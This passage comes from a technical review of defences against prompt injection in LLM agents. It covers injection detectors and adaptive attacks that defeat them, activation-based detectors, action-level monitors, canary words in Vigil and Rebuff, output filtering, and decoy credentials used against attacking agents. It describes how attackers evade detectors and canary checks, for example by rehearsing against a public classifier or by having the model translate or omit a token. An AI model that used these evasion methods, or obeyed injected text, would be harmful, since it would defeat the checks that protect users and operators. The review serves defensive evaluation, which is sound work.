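The contest is better evidence on this point because the participants had no score. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence, while the search program solved 69% of them. The comparison favours the people because hundreds of them competed against a single run of the program. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. One solved 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Participants could also watch the agent's reasoning, which an attacker emailing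 a stranger's assistant cannot do.

Hiding a detector's score also does little if an attacker can get a copy of the detector. Protect AI's classifier is public, so anyone can run it and read its scores. An attacker can't do this with a company's privately trained detector, though the contest suggests that skilled people may not need to see the scores.

Another possible defense is to combine several detectors. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reports a small test of his own open-source tool. One of its detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, and none after he rewrote them using knowledge of how it scored text. In a second test, he rewrote 20 attacks to get past a different detector. All of them evaded it, but the full set of detectors caught all 20. However, he had not rewritten those attacks to get past the full set. Nasr and colleagues found that their adaptive attacks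 still worked against several guardrails combined.

Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their results only partly support this. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack. PIGuard stopped it entirely, but the agent then completed only about half as many user tasks.

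### Injections found on real websites

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of browser agents, provides stronger evidence that detectors stop ordinary attacks. The team, from Perplexity and two US universities, assembled 38,675 pairs of web pages. Each pair has one page with an injection and a copy without it, so a detector can't score well just by learning which topics attackers prefer. Most of the injections came from live websites that Perplexity's browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026.

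Chen and colleagues prompted current general-purpose models to find injections in these pages. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall accuracy, but it flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% but missed more attacks. Chen and colleagues also trained a much smaller detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which flagged 1.4% of clean pages in HTML, the code of a web page, and 7.4% in Markdown, a simpler text format.

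Models also followed injections that they could recognise. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged the page when asked only to classify it. A separate screening call could therefore have caught most of these attacks, but with the false positives described above.

Chen and colleagues then let an automated attacker revise the injections. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks and learned from the agent's behaviour after each failure. The original injections had succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. The revised injections succeeded in 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against five other models. The study did not test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so these figures don't show how the newest models would do.

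For one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, they repeated the attack with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page first:

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Mean attempts | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| User tasks completed on clean pages | 97.9% | 91.2% |

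BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections. This is good evidence for using a detector against attacks that people publish, although the figure is probably optimistic. Perplexity found its candidate pages with an existing classifier and a list of text patterns, so the collection lacks any injection that both missed. BrowseSafe-Guard was also trained on other pages from the same collection. It mostly just delayed an attacker who kept trying.

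Users would probably not have noticed many of the successful attacks. In 182 of the 194 cases where an attack got past BrowseSafe-Guard and changed something, such as a file or message, the agent also completed the user's task.

### Repeated attempts as a warning

Counting suspicious inputs could expose an attacker who needs 17 or 30 attempts, even if the last one looks harmless.

There is little direct evidence that prompt-injection detectors work against attackers who adapt. Munirathinam built a "fatigue tracker" that keeps a running average of detector scores for each source of text. In his test, after ten inputs that scored just below the detection threshold, the tracker blocked a later, lower-scoring input from the same source. The test confirms that the code works as designed, but it doesn't measure how many real attackers the tracker would catch or how many harmless sources it would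 block.

This paragraph is inference. The SIEM rule that counts blocked prompts would catch an attacker's repeated attempts if the detector flagged enough of them. For indirect injections, the operator should count flagged documents by sender or website, because each new attempt may be in a different document.

In the adaptive test, BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flagged 6.9% of clean pages. At that rate, a harmless sender who supplies 17 documents has about a 0.5% chance of getting five or more flags, if the errors are independent. Five flags from one sender would therefore be worth investigating, but a company with 10,000 such senders would still get about 50 false alarms, and probably more, since documents from one sender tend to be similar.

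The attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts or websites, or practise elsewhere. Someone who subscribes to the same assistant and runs the same public detector can make all the failed attempts on their own setup, then send the victim only the version that worked. The victim's logs would contain a single email. The assistant's provider might have records of the practice, but would notice it only by looking for such patterns among its customers.

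Repeated attempts are most useful as a signal when the attacker can't copy the defence. A privately trained detector, an unpublished threshold or company-specific rules would push the attacker to experiment on the live system. The operator also has to log the scores of inputs that the detector lets through, because the ones it nearly blocked are part of the pattern of attempts.

Stopping an attacker early can help even if nobody identifies the attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The real figures are lower, probably because some tasks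 are much harder to attack than others. Limiting the attacker to ten attempts instead of a hundred would have roughly halved the success rate, but one in three is still far too high for an agent with access to anything valuable.

### Signals from inside the model

A company that runs an open-weight model can examine the model's internal calculations as well as the text. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five ways of doing this on two such models, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4. They used 2,000 attacks for each model and the same 1,000 harmless inputs for both. They reported results separately for attacks the model obeyed and attacks it ignored, which most tests of detectors don't do.

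Attention Tracker detects injections using attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt influences what the model computes next. Its score rises when attention moves away from the user's instruction. PIShield is a simple classifier trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones using the model's internal state at the end of the prompt.

Gupta and Tembey measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

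| Method | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention Tracker | Qwen 3.6 | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| | Gemma 4 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| PIShield | Qwen 3.6 | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| | Gemma 4 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

PIShield was better at detecting attacks that did no harm than those that did. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection leaves a strong trace inside the model but is easy for the model to refuse, while a subtler one may leave a weaker trace and still change the answer. They caution that differences in wording, length or type of attack could also explain the results.

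A single figure for all attacks can hide a detector's poor result on the attacks that succeed, as with Gakh and Bahsi's GPT-4o judge. A buyer should therefore ask for a detector's recall on attacks that succeeded against the model it will protect.

These results don't show that internal signals withstand an adaptive attacker. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some of the attacks against the models, but the attacker never saw a detector's score. Narisetty and colleagues cite earlier work in which Attention Tracker missed 69% of the attacks in one benchmark, and all of them once the attacker adapted. Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security company Operant AI, also tested only two fairly small models with one prompt layout, and they had to modify some of the methods. They didn't set a threshold for any method, so an operator can't tell from the AUROC figures how many false alarms to expect.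 Most customers of a hosted model couldn't use these methods because they have no access to its internal state.

### Checking actions instead of text

An action-level monitor checks each tool call before the application runs it and blocks any call that its rules don't allow. Progent, an open-source example, uses a language model to write rules for each task, such as which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. The model can change the rules as the task proceeds, but an ordinary program enforces them. An attacker who can manipulate the agent must therefore also influence the model that writes the rules, or find a harmful call that the rules allow.

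In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on three groups of AgentDojo tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. Averaged over three runs, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then wrote an attack meant to convince the rule-writing model that the harmful call was a necessary part of the task. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, perhaps because the new wording was less persuasive to the agent.

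The averages include a group of office tasks in which no attack worked, even without Progent. For the other two groups, the attack success rates were about 39% without Progent, 6% with it and 4% with it under the adaptive attack. On the banking tasks, the adaptive attack succeeded more often than the standard one, 3.7% against 1.9%. Narisetty and colleagues describe this difference as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than either of the standard deviations they report, 0.7 and 1.3 points. The difference is weak evidence in either direction because there were so few tasks and runs.

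Progent also reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

The low success rate is encouraging, but the test was much easier than the one the text detectors faced. Narisetty and colleagues used one handwritten attack template, while Nasr and colleagues used a search that allowed 800 tries at each case. Narisetty and colleagues also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, and they call their comparison with text detectors suggestive rather than conclusive.

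Nasr and colleagues left out a stricter defence, in which the agent plans its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. With this defence, the attack would certainly have failed in most of their scenarios, because planted text could not have added a call to the plan. They note that such designs suit only some tasks. For example, an assistant asked to read an email and carry out the request in it can't plan all its actions beforehand.

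Monitoring actions also doesn't stop false or misleading answers. In the BrowseSafe++ test with the detector on, the attacker reached 91% of the goals that required only a changed answer and 67% of those that required changing a file, a message or other stored data. An action-level monitor could block some of the changes to stored data, but a falsified summary would reach the user without any tool call to check.

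## Canary words in system prompts: the checks in Vigil and Rebuff

A canary word is a random string that an application adds to the system prompt and uses for nothing else. If it appears in the model's output, part of the system prompt has probably leaked. Unlike detectors and action monitors, this check doesn't involve classifying anything as hostile, and it works the same way however the attacker worded the request.

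### How the check works

When a session starts, the application generates a new string, adds it to the system prompt and saves a copy with the session's ID. It then searches each of the model's replies for the string, and if it finds a match, it raises an alert or blocks the reply. The string should come from a random number generator built for security, such as the one in Python's *secrets* module, whose documentation warns against using the language's default generator for security.

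By default, Vigil's canary word has 16 hexadecimal characters and Rebuff's has 8. Both tools put the canary word before the system prompt, between symbols like those that mark comments in code. When Rebuff finds its canary word in an answer, it can add the user's prompt to its database of known attacks.

The example code for Vigil and Rebuff searches only the model's answer for the canary word. A hijacked agent can send text out in an email or a web address without showing it in the chat, so the developer has to run the same search on tool calls. *Canary Tokens for LLMs*, an anonymous set of notes, recommends scanning every tool-call argument and structured field. Letters and digits stay the same when a program puts them in a web address, so a hexadecimal canary is easy to find there.

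Tools differ in what they do after a match. grith's *Canary tokens* describes a tool that blocks any outbound call containing a planted secret, without asking the user. The user guide *Canary Token Injection* describes a proxy that logs an alert but still delivers the answer, because its developers prioritize availability over blocking a possible false alarm. To block an answer, the application must hold it back until the search is complete. If it displays each word as the model writes it, the user may read the leaked text before the search finds it.

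Using a new string for every session can make an application slower and more expensive. Many providers use prefix caching, in which the server saves its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them for later prompts that begin the same way. Starting each system prompt with a different string prevents this reuse between sessions. Putting the string at the end of the system prompt avoids most of the loss. However, NVIDIA recommends placing unique session identifiers early, because a shared cache can let one customer infer another's prompts from response times. Searching the model's output would not detect this kind of leak. Gu, Li and colleagues found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between users.

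Vigil also has a mode for detecting goal hijacking, in which an attacker diverts the model to another task. The system prompt tells the model to include the canary string in every answer, so a missing string suggests that the model has stopped following its instructions. Gakh and Bahsi did not test this mode. DataSentinel's secret key works on a similar principle, and an adaptive attack defeated it.

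### Accidental matches

A hexadecimal character has 16 possible values (0 to 9 and a to f), so there are 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possible strings of 8 characters and 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, of 16. Ordinary prose almost never contains eight such characters in a row, so a chance match is likely only in an answer that includes something like a transaction number or a file hash.

Suppose an application sends 100,000 answers a day, each in its own session, and one answer in 100 contains a random 32-character hexadecimal ID. An 8-character string could start at any of 25 positions in that ID, and a 16-character string at any of 17. With 8 characters, the 1,000 IDs a day give 1,000 × 25 = 25,000 chances of an accidental match, each with probability 1/16⁸. In the second row of the table, the application compares each answer with the strings of every session from the past 30 days, or 3 million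 strings.

| What the application searches for | 8 characters | 16 characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The session's own string | one accidental match in about 470 years | one in about 3 trillion years |
| Any of 3 million stored strings | about 17 accidental matches a day | one in about a million years |

An eight-character canary word is enough for Rebuff's check because the check looks for only one string. A company that also wants to find other users' canary words needs longer ones, which add a few tokens to each prompt.

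These figures cover only false alarms that happen by chance. The model can also cause one by repeating the string in answer to a harmless question, which is more likely.

### What Gakh and Bahsi found

Gakh and Bahsi ran both checks on their 11,000 successful prompt-leak attacks against an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo. Vigil's check caught none of them, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% in any class of attack. The model repeated its instructions but left out the canary word in front of them.

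They then added a line to the end of Rebuff's system prompt. It told the model that the string was a secret to include only if someone asked for the string or for its instructions. Detection rose in every class:

| Attack | Rebuff's default check | With the added line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 0% | 41% |
| Leetspeak | 0% | 42% |
| Repeated characters | 0% | 71% |
| Demand for an agreeable opening | 1% | 71% |
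| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 72% |
| Agreeable opening and order to ignore | 1% | 94% |
| Average of all 11 classes | under 1% | 72% |

This is a large improvement, but the check missed more than a quarter of the attacks. It did worst on direct requests and leetspeak, which were among the methods that still worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the misses may not have been leaks. Gakh notes in his thesis that the model's answers varied between runs, so an attack that had worked earlier could have failed when he tested the canary.

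Gakh and Bahsi suggest two reasons why the default checks failed. First, an attacker usually asks for the "system instructions" or the "initial prompt", and the model may not count a random string as part of either. Second, the marks around the string may make the model treat it as a comment and leave it out. They based the second explanation on trying prompts by hand. Gakh's thesis casts doubt on it, because removing the marks in an earlier round of tests did not improve detection.

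The position of the string may also matter, but the evidence is inconsistent. In the thesis, placing Rebuff's string between two sentences of the system prompt raised detection to 21–84%, depending on the attack. The later paper describes the same change as still very ineffective and doesn't explain the difference. Moving Vigil's string had almost no effect in either round.

Pienaar and Anver's original demonstration of Rebuff's canary check avoided the problem because the attack they used asked the model for the "hex token" itself. An attacker who wants the instructions has no reason to ask for the token, and one who knows about it can tell the model to leave it out.

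### False alarms from the changed check

Gakh and Bahsi did not report how many harmless prompts the changed canary check flagged, but their other results imply a false positive rate between 0.6% and 1.6%, provided they calculated the totals from the same runs. Rebuff as a whole, including the changed check, flagged 34 of 1,000 harmless prompts. Its judge flagged 21, its similarity scanner 7 and its word rules none, so the canary check must have flagged at least 6. Their own combination of scanners also included the changed check and flagged 16 harmless prompts, so the check flagged at most 16.

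That is far higher than chance would produce. The added line told the model about a secret and when to reveal it, and the model probably treated some harmless questions about what the assistant could do as requests for its instructions. In an application with 100,000 prompts a day, of which 10 are attacks, the check would catch about 7 attacks and raise between 600 and 1,600 false alarms. For a version that tells the model about the string, these results don't support the claim, common among developers, that a canary match is near-certain proof of an attack. The default checks may well have had no false positives (Vigil as a whole had none), but they also detected almost nothing.

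### Searching for the protected text

Instead of planting a string, an application can use output filtering, which searches each answer for the protected text. This doesn't depend on the model copying a string that may seem irrelevant, and it can detect a leak that contains only the second half of the system prompt, which a canary at the beginning would miss. Gakh and Bahsi used this kind of text comparison to determine which of their attacks had worked.

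Checking an answer for a canary should take less computing than comparing it with the whole system prompt, because the prompt and the answer can each be 3,000 characters or longer. But the saving is unlikely to matter. A program can list every seven-word sequence in the system prompt once and look up each sequence from the answer in that list, which takes far less time than the model needs to write the answer.

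A better argument for the canary is that it reduces false alarms. System prompts contain ordinary phrases, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so a filter that matches short pieces of the prompt would block harmless answers. Matching only long sequences blocks fewer harmless answers but lets short extracts through. If someone publishes a stolen system prompt with the canary still in it, the company can also trace it to the session it came from.

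Both methods search for exact text, so a leak can escape them if the model alters the wording of the prompt. Gakh and Bahsi cite earlier attacks that made a model reverse the order of the words in its system prompt or add characters to each sentence. The attacker then restored the original. A translation, a summary or an encoding such as Base64 would have the same effect. An application can decode common formats before it searches, but a model can apply far more transformations than a developer can list.

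### Output filtering against an adaptive attacker

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested output filtering against an adaptive attacker. The target was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Its system prompt contained three secrets (an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code), five ordinary instructions and a name for the chatbot. A second copy of the model wrote ten attacks each round, analyzed the replies and revised the five most successful attacks for the next round. It could use more than 40 strategies, such as pretending to conduct an audit or asking for help with code.

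A program scored each reply from 0 to 1. It added 0.30 for each secret, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each sequence of seven or more words from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues counted any score above zero as a leak and considered a defence broken when a reply scored at least 0.9. They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, which broke within the first 25 rounds. The other eight had these results:

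| Defence | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Screening the user's input with fixed patterns and a second model | broke in round 39 |
| Rules in the system prompt against revealing secrets | broke in round 49 |
| Tags around the user's input | broke in round 84 |
| A stated order of priority for instructions | broke in round 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | broke in round 277 |
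| Output filter | no recorded leak in 500 rounds |
| All of the above combined | no recorded leak in 500 rounds |
| All combined, without the output filter | 23 small leaks in 5,000 attacks |

The defences that broke between rounds 49 and 277 relied on the model to protect itself. Input screening, which broke first, did not rely on the model, but its developers had to anticipate every way of asking for the secrets, a much longer list than an output filter has to check.

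Short tests can miss slow failures. In the first 25 rounds, the defence with rules at both ends of the prompt leaked in 0.4% of cases, and its worst score was 0.05. By round 277, its worst score was 0.95.

Deep and colleagues repeated the tests of the two configurations with an output filter and reported no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000. The larger problem is that the filter and the scoring program looked for nearly the same thing. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the system prompt, and the program counted a leak only if it found such text, so a working filter almost guaranteed a score of zero. If the model had translated a secret or spelled it out one character at a time, both would have missed it.

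Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit when discussing future work. The scoring also affected the attacker, because a translated secret would have scored zero and done little to steer the search toward more attacks of that kind. The experiment is good evidence that a filter stops exact copies under sustained attack, but it doesn't show how often secrets escaped in another form, and nobody else can check without the original replies.

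The configuration without the filter did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Its worst score was 0.10, and an exact copy of a single secret would have scored 0.30, so none of the 5,000 attacks extracted one. That was one run against one model, but it suggests that the other defences are worth combining, even though each failed alone.

Six of the paper's seven authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's services. Its most useful advice, which developers can follow without a vendor, is to keep secrets out of prompts and let a separate program use the password when the model requests an action. That way, the model has no password to leak, even in translation.

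### One user's data in another user's session

A canary can also show that one user's data has reached another user. A fault in shared memory, a cache that mixes conversations, or a search that retrieves the wrong customer's document might cause this. The application stores each canary string with its owner's name and searches every answer for strings that belong to other users.

The proxy described in *Canary Token Injection* rates a match as critical if the string came from another user and medium if it came from a different session of the same user. It rates a match on a very old string as high, because the provider may have trained a model on the prompt that contained it. The guide lists shared accounts and test users with the same ID as common causes of false alarms. Its example string has only 8 characters. If those are hexadecimal, accidental matches would also be a problem, and a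 longer string would make it more reasonable to block the answer instead of delivering it.

The guide suggests adding strings to 10% of requests in normal use. A leak that happens once would then have at most a 10% chance of detection, and probably much less. The guide says that models typically ignore the strings, so the quality of answers doesn't suffer. But a model that ignores the string may also leave it out when it reveals another user's data, as GPT-3.5-turbo did when it revealed its instructions.

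A canary string can reveal a leak only if the leaked text includes it. If a search retrieves a contract from the wrong customer's files, the answer may quote the contract but would not normally include that customer's system prompt. To detect this kind of leak, the company has to put canary strings in the documents and memory notes. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends adding them to proprietary data sent to an outside model, then watching for them in the model's responses, external logs and internet forums.

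Before release, a company can test for leaks more directly. Redfox Cybersecurity's *Testing Multi-Tenant AI Applications for Data Leakage* recommends setting up two customer accounts, planting a different string in each, and trying to retrieve one account's string from the other. The tester can ask for the string by name, so the result depends less on whether the model happens to repeat it. Redfox warns that these leaks are often intermittent, so the company should repeat the test many times and after each change to its cache, memory or search.

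### When a canary stays silent

pytector, another library that adds canaries to system prompts, states that if the output contains the canary, the system prompt has leaked, however clever the attack was. The reverse isn't true. *Canary Tokens for LLMs* treats an answer without the string as normal operation, but in the experiment by Gakh and Bahsi, the default checks also stayed silent during thousands of successful leaks.

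The canary may not be working. In version 0.3.1 of grith's tool, a canary added from the command line never reaches the running program, so the user has to edit a configuration file. A developer may also forget to search tool calls for the canary, or may delete it while rewriting the system prompt. A regular test that makes the model output its canary should reveal most of these faults, if someone checks that the alert arrives.

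The higher a working canary's recall, the more its absence from the output counts as evidence against a leak. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a session leaked its system prompt, and the canary did not appear. With a recall of 72% and a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of a leak falls to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.99), or about 22%. With the default checks, it stays at about 50%. The 22% figure applies only to attacks like those in the experiment. An attacker who asks for a translation, or tells the model to leave out the string, can reduce the recall to nearly zero.

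The lack of an alert is also very weak evidence that no attack has occurred when the attack doesn't need the system prompt. In EchoLeak, Copilot sent out details from internal files without having to reveal any of its instructions, so a canary word in the system prompt probably wouldn't have triggered an alert.

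## Decoy credentials and documents: the practice at Grafana Labs

A canary word helps only if the model copies it into its output, but a decoy credential raises the alarm when someone tries to use it. Such decoys are older than LLMs. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating decoys, credits the security researcher Spitzner with formalising the idea and lists his four kinds: fake user accounts, artificial files, dummy database records and synthetic credentials.

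### How using a decoy raises an alarm

A decoy key for Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a genuine key to an account that contains nothing of value. When someone tries it, Amazon logs the call, and a service that monitors the log sends an alert with the time and the caller's network address. A decoy web address is unique to one hiding place, and the server behind it logs every request. A decoy document contains such an address, which some programs load when they open the file. If the thief opens the document in a program that doesn't load the address, it triggers no alert.

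Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy key, so the monitoring service can raise an alarm on any use without having to distinguish attacks from normal activity. An attacker can avoid the alarm only by leaving the key alone, whether by chance or because they recognise it as a decoy.

### The deployment

Grafana Labs makes monitoring software and keeps its code on GitHub. *Canary tokens* (Grafana Labs, 2025) describes a deployment of tens of thousands of tokens, run through a paid service from the security company Thinkst. The article also promotes Grafana's own alerting product, but its operational details are useful.

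The most important decoys are AWS keys in GitHub Secrets, the store from which automated jobs fetch their passwords. Grafana puts some at the organisation level, where they can reveal a breach of any repository, and others in single repositories, where they show which one the intruder entered. Each location has its own token. Grafana also places decoy files in shared drives, decoy addresses in dummy inboxes and decoy names in unused parts of its web domain. It advises against planting many decoys in public repositories, because automated scanners looking for leaked keys would set them off.

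A decoy needs an ordinary name, such as `AWS_API_CREDS`, because the name `CANARY_TOKEN_AWS` would reveal the decoy. The monitoring service stores the token's owner, environment and location in a private field and includes them in the alert.

Alerts go to Grafana's on-call system, which posts them in Slack and notifies the security staff on duty and their managers. The responders investigate, isolate whatever the intruder reached, and replace the token. They keep the old one as evidence, since the thief may reuse or sell it. They also acknowledge each alert quickly. Otherwise, Thinkst's service groups later alerts with it, and the team could miss attempts from other addresses.

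### The intrusions of 2025 and 2026

On Saturday 26 April 2025, an attacker exploited a faulty GitHub Action, a job that GitHub runs automatically, at Grafana Labs. The fault let code from an outsider's copy of a Grafana repository run with access to Grafana's secrets. The attacker saved the secrets in an encrypted file, deleted the copied repository to hide the theft, and used a stolen credential to repeat the attack on four more repositories.

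The attacker then ran TruffleHog, an open-source tool that checks whether stolen keys work. TruffleHog called Amazon to test the decoy AWS key, which set off the alarm. According to Grafana Labs, TruffleHog recognises tokens from the free service without calling Amazon, so those would not have set off the alarm.

Grafana's staff removed the faulty Action, replaced the exposed credentials and paused all software deployments. They closed the investigation on 12 May after finding no altered code and no access to production systems or customer data.

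*Grafana security update* (2025), which Grafana Labs published two days after the intrusion, attributed the alert to a canary token, and the company's post-incident review of 16 May confirmed this. Neither report gives the hour of the theft or the alert, so outsiders can't check the company's later statement that the team contained the intrusion "within minutes". The company's accounts also differ on which repositories the attacker reached. The April report describes four of them as private, while the August article refers to five public ones.

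Grafana Labs fared worse in a second intrusion. On 11 May 2026, attackers stole credentials from the company through malicious code in software from TanStack, an open-source project. Grafana Labs (2026) reported that it detected this the same day and replaced many credentials, but missed one. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that an intruder began copying repositories at 13:28 UTC on 14 May, and that the security team became aware of a ransom claim at 08:30 on 16 May, 43 hours later.

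The review mentions no canary alert, and Grafana doesn't explain why. A plausible reason is that the intruder already had a working credential and wanted the code, and copying a repository doesn't use any of the keys inside it. A decoy key raises an alert only when someone tries to use it, so it may never catch a thief who only wants to publish what they stole.

### Decoys for AI agents

The same method works in several parts of an LLM application:

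| Decoy | Event that triggers the alert | Where it appears | What it reveals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Record in a retrieval index | A search returns the record | Retrieval span, if the document list is on | The conversation and the query |
| Key in an agent's environment or memory | Someone tries the key | Log of the decoy cloud account | Which agent's copy it was, and where the attempt came from |
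| Tool that no task needs | The model calls the tool | Tool span | The conversation, and so what the agent had just read |
| Server listed in an agent's configuration file | A program connects or calls a tool | Log of the decoy server | Which file the intruder read and what they wanted |

A decoy record should concern something no employee would look for, such as the recovery passwords of an invented project. If a search returns it in an ordinary employee's conversation, injected text may have caused the agent to run the search, and the investigator should read whatever entered the prompt before the search. An intruder who copies the whole index without searching it triggers no alert unless the record also contains a decoy key and the intruder tries it.

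Decoy records can also end up in an assistant's answers, and an employee who is given a fake password might try it. The application can prevent this by logging the retrieval and removing the record before it builds the prompt, but then the decoy key can't show whether the text later left the company. *ContextLeak* (2025) describes a related auditing method in which testers plant a marked entry in one record of a sensitive dataset to see whether a model leaks it. Its markers include random characters, rare words and false facts. False facts are a poor choice for a live index because someone may believe them.

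*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that gives the real credentials only to the program that runs the tools and gives the model decoys. An attacker who persuades the model to reveal a credential gets a fake, so the decoys protect the real credentials as well as serving as an alarm. The prototype doesn't monitor the arguments of tool calls. A decoy key realistic enough for an attacker to try would partly cover this gap.

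If an attempt to use the key comes from the agent's own server, the agent itself probably made it, but an unfamiliar address may mean that someone copied the key out first, perhaps long before. A key can stay in an agent's memory for months, so replacing it regularly narrows down when it was stolen.

Munirathinam offers five default decoy tools, with names such as `admin_shell` and `internal_debug_console`, and claims that any call to one confirms an indirect injection with 100% precision. He left this feature out of his evaluation, and the claim is too strong. A user could ask for one of these tools directly, or an agent stuck on a difficult task could try one without any attacker involved.

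A decoy server can catch an intruder on a developer's computer. In *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers*, Zeltser adds a fake server to the file that lists an agent's MCP servers. If a program requests the fake server's list of tools, someone is exploring. If it calls a tool, the arguments may show which secret or database table the intruder wanted. The server can return a decoy AWS key, which triggers a second alert if the intruder tries it.

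Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) recommends that companies not using MCP alert on any connection. It recommends that companies using MCP alert only on tool calls and leave the decoy entry disabled.

### Experiments with attacking agents

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested small open models against a mock records service with a debug page that leaked a real key. At first he placed a fake backup file and a fake internal service elsewhere on the system. He ran one session with each of two versions of these decoys, and both times the agent ignored them, took the real key and exported the records in six requests.

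He then compared three versions of the debug page, using another small model, with 20 sessions for each:

| Debug page | Sessions with records exported | Sessions with the attacker cut off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Contains a decoy key | 0 | 19 |

All the measurable prevention came from removing the leak. The decoy added detection, and the system used the alert to block the attacking client. The result of 19 out of 20 would probably be lower in other settings, because Ghifiardi told the agent which pages to visit, so it didn't have to find the bait.

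Tracebit, which sells decoys, has tested much stronger models. In June 2026 it ran 951 attacks by ten models on an AWS account. Of the agents that gained administrator access, 95.9% set off a decoy before their first critical action (Smith 2026, *New Features*). The median warning time was eight minutes (Brucato 2026, *Webinar*). Tracebit designed both the account and the decoys, so companies with fewer or less carefully placed decoys should expect a lower rate.

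An early warning alone doesn't stop an attack. For *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), Tracebit ran 773 more attacks with seven models. Even the baseline account contained ordinary decoys, yet agents reached at least one objective, such as protected data, in 70 of 71 baseline runs, and in 41 of them within five minutes. An analyst who opened a Slack alert ten minutes into the attack would have been too late in most cases.

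Tracebit then added nine kinds of trap to waste an agent's time or mislead it, including a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys. With all nine, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs. The traps helped less against the strongest attackers. OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in eight of ten runs, although its average running time rose from 9 minutes to 81. Tracebit excluded runs that ended in refusals or technical failures, which is a fair way to avoid crediting them to the traps.

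Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes decoys containing text meant to trigger a model's safety refusals. The text cut Claude Opus 4.8's rate of gaining administrator access from 93% to zero, but it would not stop a human.

Other tests also had high reported success rates, but their results are harder to compare. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues protected all 11 test machines with a mix of hidden assets, decoys and traps. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites AgentSnare, a system that lures agents into a simulated computer. Reportedly, no attack on the real computer succeeded in 15 tasks, with three attempts at each. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a decoy service that asks visiting agents about their plans. Thinkst says the service caught agents every time in internal tests, but one agent answered with an invented SSH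 key, so the answers are poor evidence of who is attacking.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a different kind of decoy that could help identify the attacker. The defender places a random identifier in text that the attacking agent will read, and the model's provider searches its logs for that identifier to find the customer's account. This can't work if the attacker runs an open-weight model privately.

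Because agents move quickly, the response to a decoy alert should be at least partly automatic. In a cloud test by Ghifiardi, his system refused an attacker's requests within 303 milliseconds of a login to a decoy system, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The system blocks a client for only 15 minutes, which limits the harm from a mistaken block.

### Attackers who recognise decoys

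Tracebit acknowledges that AI can process enough data to notice decoys that don't match their surroundings, such as a credential last used six months ago. A scheduled job could use the decoy to keep that date recent, but the monitoring service would then have to ignore the job, and an intruder could imitate the job's activity. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an attacking agent can also abandon a system it suspects is a decoy and spend its effort elsewhere.

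Suspicion can also hinder the attacker. In Tracebit's June tests, telling agents that there might be decoys cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%, according to Smith. *Rouxii* (2026) cites a similar result from a study of 130 professional security testers, in which those told that deception might be present made less progress, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. A company may therefore benefit from letting attackers know that it uses decoys, provided it doesn't reveal where they are.

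### False alarms and neglected alerts

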